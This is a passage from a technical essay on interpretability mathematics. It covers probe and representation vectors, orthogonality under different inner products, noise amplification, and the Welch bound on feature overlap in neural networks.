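Orthogonality follows only if we also assume that each feature's probe vector equals its representation vector ($v_i = w_i$), which Shi and colleagues call a tied readout. The second condition then becomes $w_i \cdot w_j = 0$. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues has a tied readout because its decoder reuses the encoder's weights. A typical sparse autoencoder does not, since it learns its encoder and decoder matrices separately. Hu and colleagues' step from distinguishability to orthogonality is therefore valid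 only for tied readouts.

### Two features 37 degrees apart

Suppose two features have the representation vectors $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, which both have length 1 and have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Feature values of 2 and 1 produce the activations $(2.8, 0.6)$. A tied readout then gives 2.8 instead of 2 for the first feature and 2.6 instead of 1 for the second.

Better probe vectors follow directly from the two conditions. The vector $v_1$ has to be orthogonal to $(0.8, 0.6)$, so it must be a multiple of $(0.6, -0.8)$, and its dot product with $(1, 0)$ has to be 1, which makes it $(1, -\tfrac43)$. In the same way, $v_2$ has to be orthogonal to $(1, 0)$ and have a dot product of 1 with $(0.8, 0.6)$, which makes it $(0, \tfrac53)$. The readings are now

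$$v_1 \cdot h = 2.8 - \tfrac43 \times 0.6 = 2, \qquad v_2 \cdot h = \tfrac53 \times 0.6 = 1$$

Both are exact, and would be for any other pair of values, because the probe vectors don't depend on the values. The earlier example with French and dogs worked for the same reason, since solving for the two values there amounted to using the probe vectors $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$.

Probe vectors that read one feature without picking up others exist whenever the representation vectors are linearly independent, the same condition under which subspaces form a direct sum. When there are more features than dimensions, no set of probes can remove all the interference, and the amount that remains depends on how many features are active at once.

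Hu and colleagues themselves use untied probes in their proof that a sparse autoencoder with suitable thresholds can recover the units. The decoder is the matrix $D$ of unit directions, and the encoder is $D^\top (DD^\top)^{-1}$. When the columns of $D$ are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the rows of this encoder are $(1, -\tfrac43)$ and $(0, \tfrac53)$, which are the probe vectors above. They describe the result as orthogonality under a different inner product.

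### What overlap costs

A drawback of overlap is that it makes biorthogonal probe vectors long. In the example, both have length $\tfrac53$, although the representation vectors have length 1. To avoid picking up the second feature, $v_1$ can use only the part of $w_1$ that is perpendicular to $w_2$. If the angle between $w_1$ and $w_2$ is $\theta$, that part has length $\sin\theta$, so the probe must scale it up by $1/\sin\theta$ to recover the full value.

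The probe magnifies noise by the same factor. Real activations also contain a remainder $\xi$ that the listed features don't explain, which adds $v_i \cdot \xi$ to the reading. If $\xi$ is random with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the noise in the reading has standard deviation $\sigma$ times the length of $v_i$. The table shows the effect for a feature that is either 0 or 1, when a researcher counts any reading above 0.5 as a 1 and $\xi$ is normally distributed with $\sigma = 0.1$.

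| Cosine between $w_1$ and $w_2$ | Angle | Length of $v_1$ | Chance of misreading the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.8 | 37° | 1.7 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 3.2 | 1 in 17 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 7.1 | 1 in 4 |

In this setting, orthogonality provides robustness to noise. The two features are distinguishable in principle at every angle except zero and 180 degrees, but in practice they become harder to tell apart as the angle shrinks. The angle at which they stop being separate units depends on the amount of noise and on how many errors are acceptable.

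When activations are noisy, the most accurate linear probe usually allows some interference. If the two features in the last row of the table vary independently around zero with variance 1, the interference-free probe has a mean squared error of 0.50, while the best linear probe has an error of 0.25. The best probe's reading is about 0.75 times the first feature plus 0.25 times the second, with less noise than the interference-free reading. A probe fitted to noisy activations therefore tends to mix features slightly, even when an interference-free probe exists.

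In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) studies features with random directions and a tied readout. Vompa limits the total error from interference and noise, and allots part of that total to each. In the simulations, either one could exceed its part if the other used less, so a reading that tolerates a lot of interference can tolerate only a little noise.

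### Nearly parallel features

Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into the formula for the activations and a second claim, which they call linear accessibility, that each value can be recovered by taking a dot product with some probe vector. They found that linear accessibility alone implies almost nothing about angles.

Their Proposition 9 concerns inputs with at most $K$ active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. In a layer with enough dimensions, every reading can stay within a chosen error while all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction, all the probe vectors point in almost the same direction, and each feature's probe vector is almost orthogonal to its own representation vector.

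The construction is short. Start with nearly orthogonal vectors $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ of length 1, one for each feature, and two more such vectors, $a$ and $b$. Then add a large multiple of $a$ to every representation vector and the same multiple of $b$ to every probe vector:

$$w_i = c_i + \lambda a, \qquad v_i = c_i + \lambda b$$

If the starting vectors are exactly orthogonal, $v_i \cdot w_j$ equals $c_i \cdot c_j$ because every other product is zero, so the reading is exact for any $\lambda$. With $\lambda^2 = 99$, all the new vectors have length 10. Any two representation vectors have a cosine of 0.99, and so do any two probe vectors. The cosine between a feature's probe vector and its representation vector is 0.01.

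The term $\lambda b$ contributes nothing to the readings and makes the probe vectors ten times as long, so using $c_i$ alone as the probe would give the same readings with a tenth of the noise. The representation vectors are nearly parallel because they share one component, and a probe orthogonal to that component can read the features as well as if the representation vectors were orthogonal to each other.

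Proposition 11 shows what rules such arrangements out. Suppose that no representation or probe vector is longer than $\gamma$, and that every reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. Then

$$\cos(w_i, v_i) \geq \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}, \qquad \cos(w_i, w_j) \leq \frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{1-\varepsilon} + \sqrt{1 - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\gamma^4}}$$

The second bound also holds for pairs of probe vectors. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, each feature's two vectors merge into one and different features become orthogonal. The usual picture of one direction per feature, orthogonal to the others, is therefore the limiting case in which reading is nearly perfect and all vectors are short. The guarantee weakens quickly away from this limit. With $\gamma = 1$ and a permitted error of 0.1, it rules out only cosines above about 0.55.

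The two features 37 degrees apart reach the bound exactly. Multiplying the representation vectors by a number and dividing the probe vectors by the same number leaves the readings unchanged, so both kinds can have length $\sqrt{5/3}$. For exact readings, the bound on the cosine is then $\sqrt{1 - 9/25} = 0.8$. Here $\gamma^2 = \tfrac53$, the factor by which the probe magnified noise, so Proposition 11 and the table describe the same trade-off.

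Real networks may keep these vectors short, because training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that should discourage long probe vectors in later layers. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested a related idea in a simulation. They applied a fixed nonlinear transformation to pairs of random numbers and trained a small network to make the numbers linearly readable again. At a layer width of 1,024, the readings were perfect with or without weight decay, but the two numbers accounted for 99% of the variation in the activations with it and only 78% without it. This fits the idea that the penalty makes networks represent the features they read out along directions with large variation, where short probe vectors are enough. With weight decay, the two numbers were also represented at right angles, each along one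 of the two main directions of variation. But the layer had 1,024 dimensions for only two features, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when features outnumber dimensions.

### Which vector is the feature's direction

A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each learned feature, a row of the encoder matrix and a column of the decoder matrix, and they often differ. Garg and colleagues note that the difference has caused confusion about which one is the "true" direction. In their framework, the encoder row is a probe vector and the decoder column is a representation vector, so each is correct for its own purpose.

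Interference between two features is measured by the dot product of one feature's encoder row with the other's decoder column. A high cosine between their decoder columns shows that their representation vectors overlap, but it doesn't imply interference. In the 37-degree example, the cosine is 0.8 and the interference is zero. The dot product describes only the linear part of the encoder, which then adds an offset and applies a ReLU or a threshold.

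Probes trained on labelled examples differ from representation vectors for the same reason. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of finding a concept's direction in image classifiers. One uses the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate images with the concept from images without it. The other subtracts the average activations for images without the concept from the average activations for images with it. To have a correct direction to check both against, they built datasets in which they controlled the concept, for example by printing a timestamp on some photographs of skin lesions. They could then compare the activations for the same image with and without the timestamp.

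In all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were, but the weights separated the two groups of images better. The interference formula predicts this, because a classifier separates the groups best when its weights turn away from anything else that varies in the images, just as $v_1$ turned away from $w_2$. This effect may also be a simpler explanation than Wattenberg and Viégas's for why the best vector for predicting a property differs from the best one for steering.

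Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that a decoder often gives weight to places with no relevant signal, simply to cancel noise that they share with other places. The remedy there is to multiply the decoder's weights by the covariance matrix of the recordings, which converts a probe vector back into a representation vector. It works in the two-feature example. If the features are independent with variance 1, then

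$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -\tfrac43 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = w_1$$

But if the features have a correlation of $\rho$, the result is $w_1 + \rho\, w_2$. The difference of averages has the same weakness, because images with one feature then tend to contain the other. If a feature regularly occurs with another, neither method can recover its own direction from labels for that feature alone.

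### Grades of readability

Recovering a feature's exact value is a demanding standard, and for a yes-or-no feature it may be enough to tell whether the feature is present. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish three grades of readability for such features:

- A feature is linearly separable if some probe gives a higher reading for every input that has the feature than for any input that lacks it. A hyperplane then divides the two groups, but the gap between them can be arbitrarily small.
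- It is readable with small error if the reading, plus a constant, is close to 1 on every input that has the feature and close to 0 on every other input.
- It is readable after a ReLU if the readings are close to the correct values on average, once the ReLU has replaced negative readings with zero.

One dimension is enough to show how these grades differ. Suppose two features have the representation vectors 1 and −1 and never occur together, so that $h$ is 1, −1 or 0. The first feature is linearly separable, since $h$ exceeds 0.5 only when it is present. It isn't readable with small error, because a linear reading should be 0 at $h = -1$ and $h = 0$ and 1 at $h = 1$, and the best line is off by 0.25 at all three points. Applying a ReLU to $h$ gives exactly these values.

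Shi and colleagues analyse the case where the two features occur independently, each with probability $p$. When both are present they cancel out, and the ReLU reading misses them. This is rare if $p$ is small, and at $p = 0.01$ the ReLU reading accounts for 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear reading accounts for only half, however rare the features are. A poor result from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing. Prieto and colleagues say such features are in non-linear superposition, and reserve "linear superposition" for overlapping features that a linear decoder can recover.

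A ReLU cannot restore information that the activations have lost. If the vectors for rock, paper and scissors are at 120 degrees to one another, each is perfectly readable after a ReLU when it is the only one present, because the other two readings are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. But if all three are present at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with none of them. A ReLU also doesn't help classify inputs that a hyperplane cannot separate. Because it never reverses the order of two readings, Garg and colleagues could show that if a cut-off works on every input after the ReLU, some cut-off also works before it.

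### Combining features in later layers

The grade matters most when a later layer has to combine features, for example to respond only when a text is both in French and about dogs. If both features are readable with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, one neuron is enough. It adds the two readings $r_1$ and $r_2$, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(r_1 + r_2 - 1)$$

The result is within $2\varepsilon$ of 1 if both features are present, and within $2\varepsilon$ of 0 otherwise. Applying the same operation to the result doubles the error again in the worst case, so an initial error of 0.01 could exceed 0.5 after six layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore add layers to their theoretical networks to push the readings back towards 0 and 1.

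Linear separability gives no such guarantee. Hänni and colleagues consider points in a square, with coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. The first feature is present when $x_1$ is positive and the second when $x_2$ is positive, so both are linearly separable. But adding the readings no longer shows how many features are present. The point $(0.9, -0.1)$ has one feature and a total of 0.8, while $(0.1, 0.1)$ has both and a total of 0.2.

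A ReLU layer can compute the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is positive exactly when both features are present. Hänni and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that no ReLU layer of any width can make "both features present" linearly separable in this example. Their argument does support the weaker conclusion that no layer can give nearly 1 for all inputs with both features and nearly 0 for all others. A layer can magnify the difference between two inputs only by a limited factor, and here inputs with and without both features can be arbitrarily close together. For example, the smaller coordinate might be 0.001 for an input with both features, and a tiny amount of noise would then reverse the answer.

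### Readable properties that are not units

Even properties that a network never learned can easily be read from it with small error. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, both hidden numbers could be read almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights once it was about 100 neurons wide. Yet those numbers accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the activations of wide random networks. They also tested six pretrained image models on artificial scenes with known layouts. The models' activations had more structure related to the layouts than random features would, but the layouts were far from dominating those activations.

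Random layers also make combinations of features readable. Hänni and colleagues proved that when few features are active at once, a sufficiently wide ReLU layer with random weights almost certainly makes it possible to read, with small error, whether both features in every pair are present. They suggest that this could explain why researchers could train probes for arbitrary "one or the other but not both" combinations in language models, although the models may not use most of them.

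## How the choice of inner product decides what is orthogonal

Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, and the dot product is only one of many inner products. Any symmetric matrix $M$ for which $x^\top M x$ is positive for every nonzero $x$ defines another:

$$\langle x, y \rangle_M = x^\top M y$$

The dot product is the case $M = I$. Every such $M$ equals $A^\top A$ for some invertible matrix $A$, so $\langle x, y \rangle_M = (Ax) \cdot (Ay)$. Changing the inner product therefore has the same effect on angles as stretching or shearing the space and keeping the dot product. A researcher needs a reason to prefer one $M$ to another before asking whether a network's units are orthogonal.

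### Same outputs, different angles

Suppose a layer produces the activations $h$ and the rest of the network computes the output $f(h)$. Now replace $h$ by $Ah$, and replace $f$ by a function that first undoes $A$, namely $f'(z) = f(A^{-1}z)$. The output is the same for every input. Each representation vector $w$ becomes $Aw$, and each probe vector $v$ becomes $A^{-\top}v$, which keeps the readings unchanged:

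$$(A^{-\top} v) \cdot (A h) = v \cdot h$$

For the two features with a cosine of 0.8 in the previous section, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, one choice of $A$ is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac43 \\ 0 & \tfrac53 \end{pmatrix}$$

It turns both the representation vectors and the probe vectors into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The features are now orthogonal, although no reading or interference term $v_i \cdot w_j$ has changed.

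The transformation does not make the features easier to read. The matrix $A$ transforms the noise as well as the features, making the noise larger in some directions than in others. The chance of misreading a feature therefore stays at 1 in 740, as in the earlier table, even though the angle is now 90 degrees. Angles predict errors only in coordinates where the noise is equal in all directions. If researchers knew the covariance matrix of the noise, they could use its inverse as $M$.

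Hu and colleagues conclude that the dot product has no special status, because a network's behaviour determines its activations only up to an invertible linear transformation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out which properties these transformations preserve. All of them preserve linear independence, the dimension of a subspace and whether one subspace contains another, but only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles.

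Yao and colleagues also prove that no rule for converting probe vectors into representation vectors works consistently in all coordinates, except the trivial rule that sends everything to zero. An inner product provides a conversion rule, so anyone who takes the cosine between a probe and a steering vector has chosen an inner product. The choice is easy to miss because both vectors are lists of $m$ numbers. Some training methods also depend on an inner product. For example, a sparse autoencoder minimises Euclidean error, so training it on $Ah$ instead of $h$ can produce a dictionary that isn't just the original multiplied by $A$. A difference of averages doesn't require an inner product, since replacing $h$ with $Ah$ just multiplies the difference by $A$.

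### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the reparameterisation argument for the last step of a language model. There the model represents the text $x$ as a vector $\lambda(x)$ and has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$ in its vocabulary. The probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$. Multiplying every $\gamma$ by $A$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}$ leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the training objective depends only on them.

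Park and colleagues choose an inner product based on the meanings of concepts. They treat a concept as something that can change on its own, such as male⇒female or English⇒French. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot change to both languages at once. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

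The direction of a concept $W$, written $\bar\gamma_W$, is the one that differences such as $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ and $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ share. It works as a probe vector, because $\lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma_W$ is proportional to the log-odds of "queen" against "king". A second vector, $\bar\lambda_W$, is what one adds to $\lambda(x)$ to change $W$ and no concept separable from it. Park and colleagues prove that for any separable concept $Z$,

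$$\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_W > 0, \qquad \bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

Apart from scale, this is the biorthogonality of the previous section, and it holds in any coordinate system. A causal inner product with matrix $M$ also links the two kinds of vector by $\bar\lambda_W = M\bar\gamma_W$, so after the matching change of coordinates, the same vector can be used for both reading and steering.

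To find $M$ directly, researchers would need about as many known concept directions as there are dimensions. Park and colleagues instead assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension. They pick the simplest option, the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, and acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring it:

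$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma' \rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \bar\gamma'$$

Suppose a vocabulary has only four words, with the vectors 0 for "king", $a$ for "queen", $b$ for "roi" and $a + b$ for "reine", where $a$ and $b$ are linearly independent. The formula makes the gender direction $a$ and the language direction $b$ exactly orthogonal, whatever their original angle, because each combination of gender and language occurs once. If "reine" is missing, gender and language become correlated in the vocabulary, and the angle is 60 degrees, again whatever it was originally. In this small example, the angle depends only on which combinations of the concepts occur in the vocabulary, not on how the network arranged them.

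### Evidence for the causal inner product

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2-7B (4,096 dimensions, 32,000-token vocabulary). For 26 of them, the concept's direction aligned much better with word pairs that differ in that concept than with random pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, as in "bus" and "seats". Under the causal inner product, most concepts were nearly orthogonal, while related ones, such as the ten concerning verbs, were noticeably less orthogonal to each other. In a steering test, a large enough step along $\bar\lambda$ for male⇒female made "queen" the most likely word after "Long live the", but barely changed the odds of "King" against "king".

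The researchers were surprised that the dot product also made most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 roughly orthogonal. It did worse on some concepts. For example, frequent⇒infrequent overlapped with many concepts that should be separate from it. In Gemma-2B, the dot product did not reflect meaning, while the causal inner product still gave the expected pattern.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that this near-orthogonality would appear for almost any set of concepts. Using the causal inner product amounts to whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the unembedding vectors equal variance in every direction. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening would make all its word vectors orthogonal, up to a small correction for their average, and any invented set of concepts would pass the test.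 Real models have more words than dimensions, but random vectors in $m$ dimensions are still nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two such vectors has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 1/64 in LLaMA-2-7B.

Golechha and colleagues checked this with the code from a follow-up study, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extended the approach to more than 900 concepts. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", had the same geometry as animals, and so did an untrained model's random unembedding vectors.

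The other results are less independent of the disputed one than they seem. The blocks of related concepts could arise from shared words. For example, "accept" to "accepts" and "accept" to "accepted" both subtract the vector for "accept", so their cosine is 0.5 even if the three word vectors are orthogonal and equally long. The steering test repeats the measurement of angles in another form, because adding $\alpha\bar\lambda_W$ at the last step changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" by exactly $\alpha$ times the causal inner product of $\bar\gamma_W$ with the difference between the vectors for those two words. Random vectors would not reproduce the finding that word pairs for one concept share a direction, and that finding does not depend on orthogonality.

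*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether whitening helps transfer a concept's direction from one language to another, using 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening beat ordinary alignment in 50.3% of the 68 cases. A control version with the same variances along randomly chosen directions beat ordinary alignment in 51.0%, so the specific directions that the causal inner product picks out did not help with this transfer.

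The same experiments partially supported the theory. The formula $\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ implies that steering directions should lie more in directions where unembedding vectors vary little, because the inverse covariance shrinks the components along high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues found this pattern in differences of average activations and in the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders, and the opposite pattern in differences between unembedding vectors. But the weights of trained probes, which should resemble $\bar\gamma_W$, also lay in the low-variance directions.

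### The atomic inner product

The causal inner product applies to the last step of a language model and to concepts that can be expressed by changing one word. Golechha and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to define "truthfulness" this way. Hu and colleagues wanted an inner product for any layer, so they built one from the units themselves. Their atomic inner product makes different units orthogonal. They also require all units to have the same length $c$, because the order of the units is arbitrary and gives no reason to treat them differently.

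With the units as the columns of a square matrix $D$, these two requirements are $D^\top S D = c^2 I$, and solving for $S$ gives

$$S = c^2 (D D^\top)^{-1}$$

For the pair with a cosine of 0.8 and $c = 1$, the result is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac43 \\ -\tfrac43 & \tfrac{41}{9} \end{pmatrix}$$

The vectors $S w_1$ and $S w_2$ are the biorthogonal probe vectors from the previous section, so under $S$ both units have length 1 and their inner product, $w_1 \cdot S w_2$, is zero. When $D$ is square and $c = 1$, Hu and colleagues' encoder, $D^\top S$, is $D^{-1}$.

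The construction makes any $m$ linearly independent vectors in $m$ dimensions orthogonal, even if two of them are only 8 degrees apart or all of them were chosen at random. Orthogonality under the atomic inner product therefore shows only that the $m$ units are linearly independent, so it can't be used to decide which of two linearly independent sets contains the network's basic units. To test the units, the inner product has to be derived from something other than the units themselves. The causal inner product at least meets that condition, since it is derived from the whole vocabulary.

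No choice of inner product can make more than $m$ units orthogonal in $m$ dimensions. Suppose nonzero vectors $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ are mutually orthogonal under some $M$ and $\sum_i a_i d_i = 0$. Taking the inner product of this sum with $d_j$ gives $a_j \langle d_j, d_j \rangle_M = 0$, so every $a_j$ is zero and the vectors are linearly independent. An $m$-dimensional space contains at most $m$ linearly independent vectors, so $n \leq m$.

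For overcomplete dictionaries, Hu and colleagues keep the formula with $c = 1$, $\tilde S = (DD^\top)^{-1}$, but it no longer gives every unit length 1. The matrix of all inner products, $G = D^\top \tilde S D$, is a projection of rank $m$. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the $n$ units, so they add up to $m$ and average $m/n$. For rock, paper and scissors at 120 degrees in a plane, the squared lengths are $\tfrac23$ and the inner products are $-\tfrac13$, while the cosines are still $-\tfrac12$. With 4,096 units of equal length in 512 dimensions, the inner products would be one-eighth of the cosines. A stability score that uses inner products in place of cosines can therefore be small because the vectors are short, as well as because they are nearly orthogonal.

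The empirical case for the atomic inner product comes from *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the theory. The paper reports that Euclidean angles between representations in GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma models cluster around a value other than 90 degrees, and that the atomic inner product moves the centre to 90. It takes this as evidence that the new inner product captures the underlying geometry. However, the algebra alone nearly guarantees such a result when the inner product is computed from the same vectors whose angles are measured. Because $G$ is a projection, its entries sum to between 0 and $n$, so for any 4,096 vectors that span 512 dimensions, the average inner product between different vectors must be within 0.0003 of zero.

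### Which changes of coordinates a network allows

The function $f'(z) = f(A^{-1}z)$ always exists, but a network with the same architecture may not be able to compute it. In many transformers, the obstacle is RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream vector by the root mean square of its coordinates before each block. Suppose $A$ doubles the first of two coordinates. The vector $(3, 4)$ becomes $(6, 4)$, which is 1.44 times as long, while $(0, 5)$ does not change. RMSNorm then shrinks the first vector by an extra factor of 1.44 but not the second. Because this extra factor depends on the vector's direction, no fixed matrix in the next block can correct it for every vector.

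A rotation $Q$ preserves lengths, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qh) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$, and the next weight matrix can undo the rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues (2024) used this in *SliceGPT* to rotate trained language models into coordinates where they could delete some rows and columns of the weight matrices. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, which rules out most rotations. With either normalization, all the permitted transformations preserve angles. Euclidean angles in the residual stream are therefore the same in every equivalent network of this kind, so Hu and colleagues' argument proves less than it seems to.

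Other parts of a network leave more freedom:

- RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale after normalising. At the last step, doubling one of these scales and halving the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector leaves the output unchanged but alters the angles between the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues' argument therefore still holds for stretches along the coordinate axes.
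- In attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, each position has a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, and the model uses only their dot products. Multiplying all queries by an invertible $\Lambda$ and all keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ changes nothing in the output. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting keys according to their cosine similarity, could delete different tokens in two networks that compute the same function.
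- In a layer of ReLU neurons, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. The neuron axes stay orthogonal, but the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ become $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.6.

Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network has definite weights, so its angles are facts about that network even if other networks could compute the same outputs. But they add that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must show that the angles stay the same across training runs.

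Training narrows the range of networks that result. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. A weight of 4 followed by a weight of 1 has the same effect as two weights of 2, but a penalty of 17 instead of 8. Stretching the coordinates usually changes this sum, but rotating them does not, as *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) notes for the matrices it rotates. Adam, a common training algorithm, adapts the step size for each weight separately, so the path it takes depends even on how the coordinates are rotated.

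*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that the cosines between items depend on the penalty in a simple linear model that represents items by the product of two matrices. If the penalty applies only to the product, one can rescale the hidden dimensions freely, so the cosines are arbitrary. In one case, a suitable rescaling makes every item orthogonal to every other. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique up to rotation, so the cosines are uniquely determined. They still depend on the form of the penalty, so they need not measure similarity of meaning.

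### Why unrelated concepts are often nearly orthogonal

The way networks learn may also explain why the dot product worked as well as it did in LLaMA-2. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified language model in which each next word corresponds to a list of yes-or-no concepts and the preceding text determines only some of them. If language and gender are unrelated, finding out that the text is French should not change the odds of a female word. Those odds depend on the dot product of the text vector with the gender direction in the unembedding vectors, so the change in the text vector when the text is French must be orthogonal to that direction.

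That is another case of biorthogonality, since it relates a text vector to an unembedding direction. Jiang and colleagues can conclude that the two unembedding directions are orthogonal to each other only if each concept has the same direction in both spaces. They argue that gradient descent tends to produce this match. When training increases the dot product of two vectors, each step adds a little of each vector to the other. For example, a step of size 0.1 changes $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 1)$, which raises their cosine from 0 to about 0.2, and further steps bring them closer together. Jiang and colleagues prove that the directions converge for a simplified part of the training problem, if the vectors start orthogonal and equally long.

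In simulations with three to seven concepts, the two directions for each concept had an average cosine between 0.97 and 0.99. In LLaMA-2, directions for matching concepts were more similar than those for unrelated concepts, but much less similar than in the simulations. In the simulated models, even concepts that depended on one another had nearly orthogonal directions, so orthogonality is weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated.

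Random vectors also provide a baseline for the dot product. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.01 in magnitude, so training isn't needed to explain a value that small. Larger cosines, such as those between the directions for word frequency and many other concepts in LLaMA-2, are informative, and they can change with the inner product.

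## How sparsity keeps overlapping units distinguishable

No inner product can make more than $m$ units orthogonal in $m$ dimensions, so a larger dictionary needs another way to keep its units distinguishable. With 16,384 units in 2,304 dimensions, every activation vector can be written as infinitely many combinations of units, but nearly all of these use thousands of units at once. If only a few units are active on any input, the true combination may be the only one that uses so few. The number of units that can be active at once and still be distinguished depends on how much the units overlap and on the method for reading them.

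### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

Allowing directions to be nearly orthogonal, rather than exactly orthogonal, gains almost nothing in a plane, because three lines through a point cannot all be more than 60 degrees apart. In thousands of dimensions, it makes room for billions more directions.

One way to find them is to flip a coin for every coordinate and set it to $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. Each vector then has length 1, and the cosine between two of them is a sum of $m$ terms that are each $+1/m$ or $-1/m$. The terms mostly cancel, which is why the typical cosine is only about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Much larger cosines are extremely rare. Garg and colleagues use a standard inequality for sums of random terms to bound their probability:

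$$P(|\cos| > \mu) \leq 2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$$

A set of $n$ vectors has fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair's overlap exceeds $\mu$ is below $n^2 e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. This bound is at most 1 for $n$ up to $e^{m\mu^2/4}$, so some set of $n$ vectors has no such pair. Doubling the number of dimensions $m$ therefore squares the number of vectors the bound allows.

With 2,304 dimensions and a permitted cosine of 0.2, the formula gives about 10 billion directions. At 0.1 it gives only 317, fewer than the 2,304 directions that can be exactly orthogonal. The argument is useful only when the permitted cosine is several times the typical cosine of $1/48$, or about 0.02.

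### A floor on the overlap

The coherence of a dictionary, $\mu$, is the largest absolute cosine between any two different units. If there are more units than dimensions, it cannot be arbitrarily small. Shi and colleagues derive the limit from the matrix $G = D^\top D$, which lists the cosines between all $n$ units when each has length 1:

1. The diagonal entries of $G$ are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$.
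2. At most $m$ eigenvalues are nonzero, because the units lie in $m$ dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, so it is at least $n^2/m$.
3. That sum is also the sum of the squares of all entries in $G$. Subtracting the $n$ diagonal entries leaves at least $n(n-m)/m$ for the overlaps.
4. There are $n(n-1)$ off-diagonal entries, and the largest square is at least the average.

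The result is the Welch bound:

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

For rock, paper and scissors at 120 degrees in a plane, the bound and the coherence are both $\tfrac12$. For a pentagon, the bound is 0.61 but the coherence is 0.81. The pentagon's total overlap is the smallest possible, but some pairs overlap more than others.

When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the bound is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$, the typical cosine between random directions. Random directions are therefore close to ideal on average, and a more careful arrangement can only reduce the few unusually large cosines.

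### From pairs to combinations

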